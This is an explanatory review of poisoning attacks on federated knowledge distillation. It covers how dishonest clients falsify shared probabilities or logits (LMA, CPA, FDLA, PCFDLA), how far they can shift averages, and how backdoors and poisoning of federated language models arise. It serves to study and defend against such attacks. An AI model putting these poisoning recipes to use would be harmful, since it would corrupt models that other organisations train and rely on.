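# Poisoning in federated knowledge distillation, and defences that trace contributions to their source

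## How federated distillation works and where an attacker can interfere

Federated distillation lets several parties, called clients, train machine-learning models together without sharing their data or their models. Each client runs its own model on inputs that all clients can see, sends only its predictions, and then trains on the group's combined predictions. The method is a branch of federated learning, in which clients more often exchange their models' weights (the numbers a model learns during training) or updates to those weights. It suits hospitals, drug companies and makers of phones or sensors, which hold data that they can't or won't share.

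Clients have to trust each other a good deal, because each one trains on others' predictions without being able to inspect the data or model behind them. A dishonest client can send wrong predictions, and the others will learn from them. Researchers have proposed filters, reputation scores, tamper-evident ledgers, cryptographic proofs and methods for tracing a fault back to its source. Many of these start from a record of who contributed what, but such a record may not protect anyone unless the contributions themselves are also checked. Whether it does depends partly on what the clients send and who combines it.

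### Distillation between two models

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the standard form of distillation. A trained model, the teacher, makes predictions on a set of inputs, and a second model, the student, trains to reproduce them. Each prediction gives a probability for every class. The small probabilities of wrong classes are useful because they show which mistakes are near misses and which are absurd.

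A classifier first produces a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model is given a photo of a cat and produces the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At $T=4$ they are 55%, 33% and 12%. The order is the same, but the softer probabilities give the student a stronger signal about the unlikely classes. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses $T=1$ afterwards.

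Training minimises the student's loss, which is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. The loss grows when the student gives little probability to an answer that the teacher favours. If the true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second cross-entropy term for them, usually with a much lower weight.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft predictions. They then removed every 3 from the student's training inputs. After one correction to its built-in bias against that class, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student can therefore learn a skill that none of its training inputs display, which makes distillation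 useful but also makes poisoning harder to detect by inspecting those inputs.

### One round among many clients

Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, replaced the single teacher with the average of a group. Before the collaboration begins, each client trains its model on a labelled public dataset and then on its private data. After that the clients repeat a cycle:

1. Each client runs its model on a sample of the public dataset and sends the class scores to a server.
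2. The server averages the scores, input by input, and the clients download the result.
3. Each client trains its model to match the average on those same public inputs.
4. Each client trains for a few more passes on its private data, and the next round starts.

The test of this scheme used ten clients, each with a different network design, that communicated through 5,000 randomly chosen public images per round. Collaboration raised test accuracy by 20% on average over training alone, leaving most clients only a few percent below the accuracy they would have reached by pooling all the private data.

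In one of the harder tasks, a client might see wolves as its only example of a large carnivore during training, then have to put lions in the same group at test time. It could learn that only from other clients, and it had no lion data of its own to check what it received.

A common way to write the client's objective appears in Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SVAFD*, a proposal for secure aggregation. In simplified notation, client $k$ minimises

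$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_k(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{KD}\big(f_k(x),\, \bar{Y}(x)\big)$$

averaged over its examples. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy between the model's output $f_k(x)$ and the true label $y$ in the private data. The second is the distillation loss, which measures the distance from the group's combined prediction $\bar{Y}(x)$. FedMD alternates between the two goals instead of adding them up, and pursues the second on public inputs. Either way the weight $\lambda$, or the time that a client spends on matching the group, works in both directions. At zero the client is immune to everyone else's lies and learns nothing from anyone.

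Clients accept this exposure because sharing predictions lets them use different model architectures and can reduce traffic. Averaging weights requires identical architectures, while predictions have the same format whatever model produced them. Traffic depends on the number of classes and public inputs instead of the size of the model. *Who to Trust?* (2025) reports that in one text-classification task, a distillation client sent about 2 megabytes over 25 rounds, compared with 172 megabytes over 5 rounds for SCAFFOLD, a method that exchanges model updates. With 100 image classes and more public samples, the difference was proportionally smaller, at 50 megabytes compared with 468.

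### Variants that change the attacker's position

The term "federated distillation" covers many designs. In their survey *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that it has no precise definition and that its meaning varies from paper to paper. Several of the differences between designs matter for security.

In the early version, described in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (2018), each client averages its model's outputs over all its private examples of a class, such as the digit 7, and uploads one vector per class. This needs no public dataset and leaves an attacker only a few vectors to falsify. The attacker can distort the average output for a whole class but can't target a single input. The method performs poorly on non-i.i.d. data, where clients hold different mixes of classes. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020),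 in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, found that the class averages are then close to the plain labels, which the clients already have.

DS-FL works per sample, as FedMD does, but its public inputs are unlabelled, so the clients' combined predictions serve as the labels. The DS-FL paper reports up to 99% less traffic than weight averaging, at similar or better accuracy. Unlabelled data is much easier to obtain, but it gives the server no correct labels to check predictions against. When two clients disagree about a public image, the server can't use the dataset to tell which of them is wrong.

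Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) drop the public dataset in *FedCache* because they consider it unrealistic to expect one that resembles every client's private data. Each client uploads a hash (a compressed code) and a label for every private sample once, then keeps sending its model's current logits for those samples. For each sample, the server finds the stored samples of the same class with the most similar hashes, 16 in the main experiments, and sends back the average of their logits. With 300 clients on a standard image task, *FedCache* transferred 0.19 gigabytes to reach a set accuracy, while the most data-efficient rival that reached it transferred 10.69.

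A malicious client has a weight of 1/300 in a plain average over 300 clients, but in FedCache a single false entry has a weight of 1/16 in any average that includes it. A client that registers many similar samples might account for more. In FedCache, the malicious share α, the fraction of clients the attacker controls, is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular training target is false.

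The form of the message matters at least as much. Suppose five clients look at the cat photo from before, and one of them is an attacker. If the clients send probabilities, the four honest ones send 88% cat, 12% dog and 0.2% truck, and the attacker sends 100% truck. The average is about 70% cat, 10% dog and 20% truck, so cat still wins. If they send raw logits for the same three classes, the honest clients send 5, 3 and −1, and the attacker sends 5, 3 and 99. The average logit for truck is then 19, which softmax converts to a probability of nearly 100%, so one client out of five decides the outcome.

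Li and Wang exchanged raw logits in their experiments and did not expect that using probabilities instead would make much difference. That may well be right when every client is honest. If a client is dishonest, a server that accepts logits has to limit their range or convert them to probabilities before averaging.

For probabilities, Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, put the limit in general form. ("Byzantine" is the usual word in this literature for clients that may behave in any way at all.) The average prediction splits into two parts,

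$$\bar{Y} = \alpha\, Y_B + (1-\alpha)\, Y_H$$

where $Y_B$ is the mean of the malicious predictions and $Y_H$ the mean of the honest ones. Two probability vectors can never lie further apart than $\sqrt{2}$, so the attackers can drag the average at most $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ away from the honest mean. Plain weight averaging has no such ceiling. There, one client that knows the other updates can choose its own so that the average comes out as any model it likes.

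Some designs lose part of this advantage. In *RIFLE* (2026), designed for networks of small connected devices, clients can send gradients for the model's final layer along with their logits. Roux and colleagues note that when clients send both parameters and predictions, an attacker can use both routes.

Designs also differ in who combines the predictions and what the clients receive back. In FedMD, clients receive averaged scores and each updates its own model. In the version that Roux and colleagues study, the server trains a model on the averaged predictions and sends its weights to every client, so all clients start the next round from the same possibly damaged model. Other designs have no server. In *TallyTrain* (2026), neighbouring clients exchange predictions directly, and *Decentralized and Model-Free Federated Learning* (2021) describes an earlier peer-to-peer scheme. These designs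 give an attacker no central server to corrupt, but there may also be no party that sees all the predictions together, which makes an unusual one harder to notice.

Federated distillation can also train language models. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026), each client reads a set of shared probe texts and uploads its logits for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A hub averages them and trains a student. The classes are now the entire vocabulary, so the messages are no longer small. Over a 352-kilobit satellite link, one upload takes about 39 minutes with compression and 2.6 hours without. *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) pairs a large model on the server with small ones on the clients. In *FLoKD* (2026), the parties exchange internal activations from small trainable add-ons to a shared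 model. Clients can also exchange text that their models have written. A student then trains on whole passages, which can carry opinions or instructions as well as errors, and the limit on averaged probabilities no longer applies.

### The entry points

An attacker can poison a client's training data, for example by mislabelling examples or by feeding bad readings to a sensor without its owner's knowledge. The client's software then runs correctly, but its predictions come from a model that has learned the wrong thing. This case is difficult for defences built on records and proofs, because a signature would correctly show who sent the predictions, and a proof could correctly show that the client's model produced them, even though the training data was poisoned.

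Falsifying the uploaded predictions is more direct. The attacker doesn't need a trained model or any data. It can submit any vector the format allows and choose a different false prediction for each public input.

The public dataset gives an attacker a third way to interfere. Itahara and colleagues consider what happens when someone adds unsuitable material to it. Honest clients then give unclear or conflicting predictions on those inputs, and everyone trains on those predictions. No client has misbehaved, so a log of client contributions would not identify the source. The people who assemble the dataset are also limited in how selective they can be, because the method needs public inputs that resemble private data they can't see. *Federated Distillation*, another survey, by Li, Gou and colleagues (2024), treats that resemblance as crucial to the approach.

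The last point of attack is the server, which collects every upload and decides what the clients get back. Most researchers who study poisoning assume that the server is honest, but Wen and colleagues consider one that may return poisoned predictions or false evidence that it aggregated correctly. They also warn that in existing secure aggregation protocols, a server may need only one client's help to forge such evidence. If the server also keeps the record of contributions, that record is only as reliable as the server.

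### What attackers want, and what researchers let them do

An attacker's simplest aim is untargeted poisoning, which means making the models worse in general. The damage is measured as lost accuracy, which the victims can in principle detect if they have good test data.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model works normally on all other inputs, so a defence that monitors only accuracy may not detect the backdoor. Researchers therefore report both accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the fraction of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

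With language models, an attacker may want other clients' models to produce harmful or slanted content. The attack can succeed without a trigger and without lowering the usual test scores. People may also disagree about whether a given output is harmful.

How strong an attack looks depends a lot on the assumptions behind it. Roux and colleagues make assumptions typical of the poisoning literature. They assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious, that malicious clients may collude, and that they see every honest client's predictions before sending their own. The server doesn't know which clients are malicious, but it can tell which client sent which predictions because identities stay the same from round to round. The honest clients all draw their data from the same distribution as the public dataset.

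Some of these assumptions favour the attacker. Few real attackers could read everybody's predictions in advance, though this is a sensible worst case to test. The last two assumptions help the defender, and they matter more for tracing. If a client can leave and come back under a new name, it loses its bad record, and if it can register fifty names at once, it also raises α. When honest clients hold similar data, they mostly agree, so a malicious client stands out. Hospitals with different patients will disagree even when all of them are honest, and Roux and colleagues leave that case out because it causes serious problems without an attacker.

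Wen and colleagues assume that mobile devices join and leave unpredictably and that clients may collude with the server. Some applied papers instead assume that no participant is malicious. *FD-IDS* uses distillation to detect intrusions in networks of connected devices, but it treats the server and all clients as trusted, which is a risky assumption for a security tool.

### Where federated distillation is in use

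Nearly all of this research simulates the clients on one machine, using standard datasets. The clearest real case is Effiris, a drug-safety platform built by Lhasa Limited, a British not-for-profit company. It predicts whether a molecule will act on biological targets where it could cause side effects. Seven pharmaceutical companies tried it out together, and *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* (Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger, 2023) describes the trial from the perspective of Roche, one of the seven.

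Local models trained on each company's own labelled compounds predicted the activity of more than 300,000 unlabelled public molecules. Lhasa combined the predictions, discarded those with very low reliability scores, ranked the rest by how decisive they were, and kept 20,000 per target to train the shared model, ideally half active and half inactive. This filtering is meant to improve quality, not to detect dishonest members. A dishonest member would probably cheat by falsifying the labels on its own compounds, since the platform's software handles the later steps.

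The results were mixed when Roche tested the models for five targets, on compounds it had measured in 2020 or later. By the main score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), a model trained only on Roche's own data did best for two targets. An Effiris model refined with Roche data did best for two others, scoring 0.56 and 0.29. In *Using privacy preserving federated learning to enable pre competitive cross industry knowledge* (2023), Lhasa Limited required a score above 0.2 to count knowledge as transferred, which is not a high bar, and six of eight targets met it.

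A trial with eight companies led to a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Lhasa Limited's *Advancing drug discovery though data-driven federated learning* reports that sharing knowledge significantly improved the models. The next phase was to explore how partners could apply it to their own compounds, so the work still seems to be at the research stage. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that federated learning is gaining ground in the industry, but not all of it is distillation. MELLODDY, a project with ten pharmaceutical companies, combined gradients, as *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* explains.

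A consortium like the one around Effiris is much less hostile than the threat models assume. Its members are known companies that can't easily return under a new name. But they joined on the promise that nobody could recover their secrets from the shared data. Lhasa Limited advertises that the original private labels stay "anonymous and untraceable", and Bassani and colleagues consider users' inability to trace the merged data back a safeguard. If one member's labels were false, the others could not identify that member from the training set they had received. Any record of who sent what would have to be made at Lhasa, before the merge.

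## False predictions that lower accuracy

In a group like the one around Effiris, one dishonest member would be a seventh of the clients, or about 14%. Researchers who study untargeted poisoning of shared predictions usually give the attacker 10% to 45% of the clients. They report effects ranging from no measurable harm to a loss of 35 percentage points in accuracy. Most of that range can be explained, starting with how far a minority can move an average.

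### How far a minority can move the average

If every client sends probabilities, the average prediction stays within $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ of the mean of the honest clients' predictions. Roux and colleagues use this limit to derive a limit on the effect on training.

A model learns by following the gradient of its loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. For the two usual losses, cross-entropy and squared error, the gradient is the gap between the model's output and its target, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the model and the input. When the target moves, the gradient therefore moves in proportion:

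$$\big\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar{Y}) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(Y_H)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\alpha\,\|Y_H - Y_B\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,C\,\alpha$$

The left side is the error the attackers introduce into the gradient. $C$ depends on the model's current weights and the public inputs, but not on the predictions the attackers send in that round. If training on the poisoned average reaches a point where its gradient is zero, the gradient for the honest targets at that point has norm at most $\sqrt{2}\,C\,\alpha$. The attackers can keep the model from settling exactly where it would have with honest targets, but the discrepancy shrinks to zero with $\alpha$.

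This limit applies to gradients, not to lost accuracy. $C$ may be large for a big network, and a network with a small gradient can still be a poor classifier.

Weight averaging has no such limit, as a short calculation shows. To make the average of $N$ clients come out as $\tilde{w}$, client $j$ sends

$$w_j = N\tilde{w} - \sum_{i \neq j} w_i$$

If 19 honest clients each send 1 for a weight, a single attacker can bring the average across all 20 clients to −5 by sending −119. The attacker couldn't do this if the clients sent probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1.

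What matters most for accuracy is whether the attackers can change which class comes out on top. Suppose the honest mean for some image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and every malicious client puts all its probability on the third class. The third class overtakes the first when

$$\alpha + 0.1\,(1-\alpha) \;>\; 0.6\,(1-\alpha), \qquad\text{that is, when } \alpha > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

In general, if the honest clients' mean prediction puts their top class ahead of the attackers' chosen class by $m$, the attackers must make up a fraction $\alpha > m/(1+m)$ of the clients. For an honest mean of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the lead is 0.97, so the attackers need just over 49% of the clients. On the uncertain image, they need fewer clients if they back the second class instead of the third, because the lead is then only 0.3 and just over 23% is enough.

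The same formula shows which images' labels a given share of malicious clients can flip. If 10% of the clients are malicious, they can flip the label only where the honest lead is under 11 percentage points. This limit rises to 25 points at 20%, 43 at 30% and 82 at 45%. So the attackers do most of their damage on images that honest clients find hard, which includes most images in the early rounds, before the honest models have learned much.

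### Choosing the most damaging wrong answer

Roux and colleagues designed two attacks for this setting. In the loss-maximisation attack (LMA), the malicious clients all give a probability of 1 to the class with the lowest average probability in the honest predictions for each public image. They do this to maximise the loss between the poisoned average and the honest mean. The loss is a convex function of the attackers' prediction, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of allowed predictions, where one class has all the probability. The corner for the least likely class gives the highest loss.

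However, LMA isn't the best way to flip labels. If the honest mean is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), malicious clients using LMA would predict the third class, and they would need to make up a third of all clients to flip the label. If they predicted the second class instead, 23% would be enough.

In the class-prior attack (CPA), the attackers run a trained model on the public dataset and measure which class probabilities tend to rise and fall together. If the honest clients think an image shows a ship, the attackers all vote for the class least similar to a ship by this measure, which might be a dog. Roux and colleagues gave the attackers a fully trained model. They admit that this assumption is unrealistic and present CPA as a worst case, but an attacker might instead use the server's model from an earlier round.

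The tests of both attacks used 20 clients, nine of them malicious, so α was 0.45. The clients held equal random portions of the data and communicated for ten rounds, and the server took a plain average of their probabilities. In a third attack, run for comparison, the malicious clients agreed on a random label for each image. The table shows the final test accuracy in percent. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 contain small photos in ten classes, and Clothing1M contains photos of clothes in 14 classes.

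| Dataset | All clients honest | Random labels | LMA | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 73.4 | 68.4 |
| Clothing1M | 69.0 | 69.4 | 40.3 | 33.7 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, LMA lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 41.8%. The experiments used only two random seeds, and some results are noisy. For example, the standard deviation for LMA on CIFAR-10 is 8.6 points.

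Random labels do little damage, even though in all three attacks nine of the 20 clients put their full weight on one class, usually a wrong one. This is probably because a student can't learn a random error. Suppose there are ten classes, and the honest clients are completely certain and right. Over many similar images, the random votes spread the attackers' 45% evenly, adding 4.5% to each class. The right class then averages 59.5% and every other class 4.5%. Because the random labels follow no pattern, the student learns something close to that average and still answers correctly.

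With CPA, the attackers name the same wrong class for every image of a ship. That class gets 45% every time and the right class gets 55%, so slightly less confident predictions from the honest clients are enough to put the wrong class ahead. The student also has a consistent rule to learn. With LMA, the least likely class probably varies more between similar images, which would fit LMA's weaker results on all three datasets.

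The server trained its model from scratch in every round, which may have limited the damage. It did this because early training on inaccurate predictions otherwise harmed the model permanently. Systems that keep training the same model might recover less well from a bad round. Even with training from scratch, damage can carry over through the weights that the server sends out.

### Early attacks on shared logits

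Other attacks from 2024 target designs in which clients exchange logits. They are mostly of historical interest now, but their results are still used as evidence that federated distillation is fragile, and some don't show what they seem to. Three groups each described their work as the first on the subject. Earlier tests had mostly borrowed attacks from ordinary federated learning, such as training on flipped labels.

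*Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FDLA, an attack that reassigns the scores in a prediction to different classes without changing their values. The class with the highest score gets the lowest one, and every other class gets the next higher score. In the earlier example of a cat photo, an honest client sends 88% cat, 12% dog and 0.2% truck, while an FDLA attacker sends 88% dog, 12% truck and 0.2% cat. A server that checks only the range of the values or the client's confidence would find nothing wrong.

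The experiments simulated 50 clients with uneven data and made 10%, 20% or 30% of them malicious. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photos of house numbers), and tested both the early design, in which clients send an average output per class, and FedCache, in which the server averages the logits of similar samples. On SVHN with class averages, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.1% with 10% malicious clients, 65.3% with 20% and 58.2% with 30%.

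Two much cruder attacks, uploading random numbers between 0 and 1 and uploading only zeros, lowered accuracy about as much as FDLA. With 30% malicious clients in the same test, zeros brought accuracy down to 55.4%, which is lower than with FDLA, and random numbers brought it down to 59.9%. On CIFAR-10, random numbers did slightly more harm than FDLA at 10% malicious clients in both designs. At higher shares FDLA did more harm, but by no more than about two points.

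Zeros probably do little harm to honest clients. In a plain average of logits, a share α of zeros multiplies every class score by 1−α, so the order of the classes stays the same. The losses more plausibly arise because the reported averages include the attackers' own models. If the honest clients stayed at 78.7% and the attackers' models fell to about 10%, the guessing level for ten classes, the overall average with 30% attackers would be 58.1%, close to the 58.2% reported for FDLA. The same calculation comes within about two points of the FDLA results for both datasets and both designs.

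A follow-up largely confirms this. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, explain that FDLA attackers train on their own false answers and so ruin their own models. This time they measured the honest clients separately, and FDLA hardly affected them. On SVHN with class averages, the honest clients scored 66.5% without an attack and 68.5% when 30% of the clients used FDLA. Random numbers and zeros were just as harmless. (The score without an attack had been 78.7% in the FDLA paper for what looks like the same set-up, so it's safer not to compare figures between the two papers.)

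The attack they proposed instead, PCFDLA, does harm honest clients. The attacker keeps an accurate model for itself and changes only what it uploads. It sets the score of its second most likely class to a large number $S$, and every other score, including that of the right class, to $-S$. For the cat photo, dog gets $S$ while cat and truck get $-S$. The second most likely class is a good choice because honest clients already give it a fairly high score, so it needs the smallest increase to overtake the right class.

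The size of $S$ matters even more. Suppose four honest clients send the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck, and one attacker uses $S=10$. The averages are 2 for cat, 4.4 for dog and −2.8 for truck, and softmax turns these into a probability of about 92% for dog. If the honest clients' top class leads by $g$ in logits, the attackers need

$$\alpha > \frac{g}{g + 2S}$$

to overtake it with the runner-up. With probabilities, a confident honest group could hold out against nearly half the clients. Here the required share falls towards zero as $S$ grows, so a single client in a thousand would be enough if the server accepted any number. Tang and colleagues describe the shared messages as softmax outputs, but a negative number can't be a probability, so their attack only works where the server doesn't check.

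The table gives the accuracy of the honest clients under PCFDLA, in percent, with 50 clients in total.

| Dataset and design | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, class averages | 66.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 43.8 |
| SVHN, FedCache | 44.3 | 33.6 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, class averages | 56.1 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FedCache | 53.0 | 39.8 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
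| CINIC-10, class averages | 53.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 32.1 |
| CINIC-10, FedCache | 49.4 | 36.1 | 34.8 | 28.0 |

Five malicious clients out of 50 lowered the honest clients' accuracy by 3 to 8 points with class averages and by 11 to 13 with FedCache. The larger drop fits with a single false entry having more weight in FedCache. The results are noisy, though. On SVHN with class averages, 20% malicious clients did more harm than 30%, for no obvious reason.

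A very simple check would detect PCFDLA, because each of its messages contains only two distinct numbers. Tang and colleagues also call the attack stealthy because a plot of the clients' models shows little difference between attackers and victims, but the server receives only the messages.

In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) tried to destroy as much of the information in the logits as possible. They first considered reversing every sign, but rejected this because too much information survives. If a model gives similar scores to the digits 7 and 9, those scores stay similar after the reversal, so a student can still learn that the two digits look alike.

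Their attacker prepares a shuffling table for each class:

1. It trains a classifier on the public dataset and averages the logits for all images of the class.
2. It sorts the scores into three groups, from most to least likely.
3. It tries 500 random swaps between the groups and keeps only those that make the groups more mixed.
4. It moves the largest score to the position of the smallest.

During the attack, it looks up the table for each image, shuffles the logits accordingly and multiplies them by a factor greater than 1.

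Yu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10%, 20% and 30% malicious clients. Their graphs show that at 30%, accuracy fell substantially in FedMD and DS-FL, and less in a third design, FedDF. At 10% and 20%, DS-FL held up well. Yu and colleagues credit its sharpening step, in which the server shifts the averaged prediction further towards the most likely class before the clients train on it. This makes sense while the correct class is still rated most likely, because sharpening then shrinks the attackers' contribution, but it would strengthen the error once a wrong class is rated most likely.

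Yu and colleagues explain the FedDF result by saying that FedDF applies softmax to the logits and distils on the server. A simpler explanation may be that, as they describe FedDF, clients upload weights and the server computes the logits, so it isn't clear where an attacker would insert shuffled logits. Their comparison with other attacks also needs care. For fairness, they limited a rival attack, which adds a very large vector, to the same range of values as their own, but this removes the rival's main advantage.

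Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) tested FedMD without such a limit in *A Evaluation on Robustness of Knowledge Distillation-based Federated Learning*. The task was to classify people into one of two groups from records of their age, education, job and finances. One of the four clients reversed the signs of its outputs, or added random noise to them, and then multiplied the results by 100. Scores that large leave the other three clients with almost no influence on the average. Accuracy fell from an average of 83.4% to nearly 50%, which is no better than guessing.

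### "Remarkably resilient" and a loss of 35 points

Roux and colleagues' attacks on federated distillation reduce accuracy on Clothing1M from 69% to 34%. In the same paper, they call federated distillation "remarkably resilient", a phrase that is compatible with this result but easy to misread.

In a comparison of simple attacks, the shared model in a weight-averaging system collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise instead of their weights, while the distillation system lost only a few points of accuracy when 45% of its clients sent random labels. This is a real advantage, and it comes from the format of the messages. But random labels are close to the weakest thing a group of attackers can send, so the comparison is little evidence of how distillation would hold up against a carefully designed attack. Even then, the model does not collapse completely, since 45.9% accuracy on CINIC-10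 is still far above the 10% that guessing would give.

The large losses also come from a very large share of malicious clients. At 45%, attackers can overturn any honest lead of less than 82 percentage points, and a good part of a normal dataset probably has leads that small. At 10%, they could overturn only leads below 11 points. LMA and CPA would probably do far less harm there, as long as the server accepts only probabilities and the honest clients hold similar data.

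That second condition may be the harder one to meet. Suppose every honest client has trained on plenty of trucks and gives a truck photo 90% truck and 5% car. Truck leads by 85 points, and attackers need 46% of the clients to change the averaged prediction to car. Now suppose half the honest clients have hardly seen a truck and give the same photo 20% truck and 60% car. The honest mean is then 55% truck and about 33% car, and attackers need only about 18% of the clients, with the same attack and the same limit on probabilities. This kind of disagreement among honest clients is normal in the applications that federated learning was invented for.

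Roux and colleagues tested only clients with similar data. Tang and colleagues used uneven data but also unbounded logits, so their larger losses with 10% and 20% malicious clients don't show how much of the harm comes from the uneven data. When they varied the unevenness on SVHN with FedCache and 20% malicious clients, PCFDLA lowered the honest clients' accuracy by 15 to 18 points each time. With unbounded logits, the attack's effect may not depend much on disagreement between clients. A test of LMA or CPA with probabilities, uneven data and a small share of malicious clients would be more informative than either set of results.

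### How many clients could an attacker control?

The practical importance of these attacks depends on the share of clients that are malicious, and researchers disagree sharply about what share is realistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include two researchers at Google, is the main challenge to the usual assumptions. It examines two kinds of system in which clients exchange model updates: cross-device systems, which connect thousands to billions of phones or sensors, and cross-silo systems, which connect between 2 and 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals.

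"Back to the Drawing Board" estimates that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients in a cross-device system if it only corrupts their training data, and at most 0.01% if it takes over the devices and falsifies what they send. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. The paper's example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. Controlling a quarter of them by buying and unlocking phones, at an estimated $25 each, would cost more than $6 billion. A criminal could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but would have to hide it from security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Those phones would earn more through bank fraud or ransomware than through slightly lowering the keyboard's accuracy. An insider at the app company might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but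 would probably control the server too.

When very few clients were malicious, ordinary weight averaging mostly held up in the paper's tests. With 0.1% of clients training on bad data, accuracy on a handwriting task fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. With 0.01% sending falsified updates, it fell to 73.4%. The paper counts this as robust, although 10 points is a large loss when only one client in ten thousand is malicious. A simple cap on the size of each update prevented most of the loss. Even with 1% of clients malicious, accuracy usually fell by less than a point.

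Even a small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile to an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85%, and a competitor might be happy to keep it at 80%.

Their limits on the malicious share are expert judgements, drawn from surveys and from discussions with people who know production systems. Nobody has counted compromised clients in a real deployment. They also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, and argue that a company that can't should fix this before deploying federated learning. *BadSampler* (2024), which proposes another poisoning attack, accepts the criticism that earlier work made unrealistic assumptions about the number of clients and the attacker's share, and uses production settings in its own tests.

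Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) examine fake accounts in *Fake or Compromised?*, which both extends and replies to the earlier paper, which Houmansadr also worked on. They found that researchers had been studying two different threats without saying so. Some assume that the attacker takes over less than 1% of the real clients, while others assume that it adds fake clients until they make up more than 10% of the total.

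Adding fake clients costs an attacker far less than compromising real ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred has the target app. In a system with 1,000 clients, compromising 10% of them then costs $10,000, because the attacker has to buy 10,000 devices to find 100 with the app. Adding enough fake clients to reach a 10% share takes 112 devices, or $112. Fake clients do less harm because they have no real data to guide them, but the attacker can make up for that cheaply. In one test at a 20% share, 200 compromised clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.6% and cost $20,000. One compromised client and 249 fake ones, which used synthetic data modelled on the real client's, lowered it to 13.3% for $250. In both cases the server used a median rather than a plain average.

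They agree that large services such as Gboard and Siri can keep fake clients out. The risk is to systems that run on third-party software or on poorly secured devices such as traffic cameras. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), identity checks and limits on how many clients may join per round can make mass registration harder.

Attacks with fake clients may take even less effort in federated distillation than in weight-based systems, where the attacker needs realistic data to craft an update that will pass. In a design like FedMD, every client downloads the group's average prediction for each public input, so a fake client could read the likely right answer and the runner-up from the last round's average.

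In *XFED*, the newest reply, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) accept that an attacker could hardly coordinate 20% of a large system. With a million clients, 200,000 devices would have to stay in regular contact with a control server, which security software could notice and shut down. They therefore propose an attack that needs no coordination. In their scenario, malware spreads through a malicious app or a corrupted software update and stays inactive until the device takes part in federated learning. It then alters the device's contribution using only the local data and the shared models received so far. In tests on six datasets, this attack got past eight defences and did more harm than six earlier attacks.

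This removes one of the obstacles that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, but the main one remains. The malware still has to infect a fifth of one app's users and stay unnoticed. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware campaigns to show that silent infection is possible, but these campaigns don't show that anyone could infect that large a share of one app's users.

Their argument carries over well to shared predictions. A PCFDLA attacker needs only its own model to find the second most likely class, and attackers with similar models will mostly pick the same one without communicating. LMA and CPA need an estimate of the mean of honest clients' predictions, which a client might take from its own predictions or the previous round's average.

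But most proposed uses of federated distillation have far fewer participants than Gboard. One dishonest hospital in a group of 20 is 5% of the participants, and one dishonest company in a group of seven is 14%, so a dishonest share of 0.01% can't occur. Such groups are protected by their members' contracts, professional IT staff and concern for their reputations. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that falsified updates are unlikely to be a major risk for them, and Mouri and colleagues consider a conspiracy between several institutions unrealistic.

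It seems unlikely that nine hospitals out of 20 would be malicious, so the 45% in the tests of LMA and CPA is best read as a stress test. A single bad member is much easier to imagine, whether through a disgruntled employee, a hacked server or a company that wants its competitors to have a worse model. If the group exchanges probabilities, one member out of seven can flip a label only where the others' average lead is below about 17 percentage points. If the group exchanges raw logits without a limit, one member can decide every label.

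## Hidden triggers and their spread from client to client

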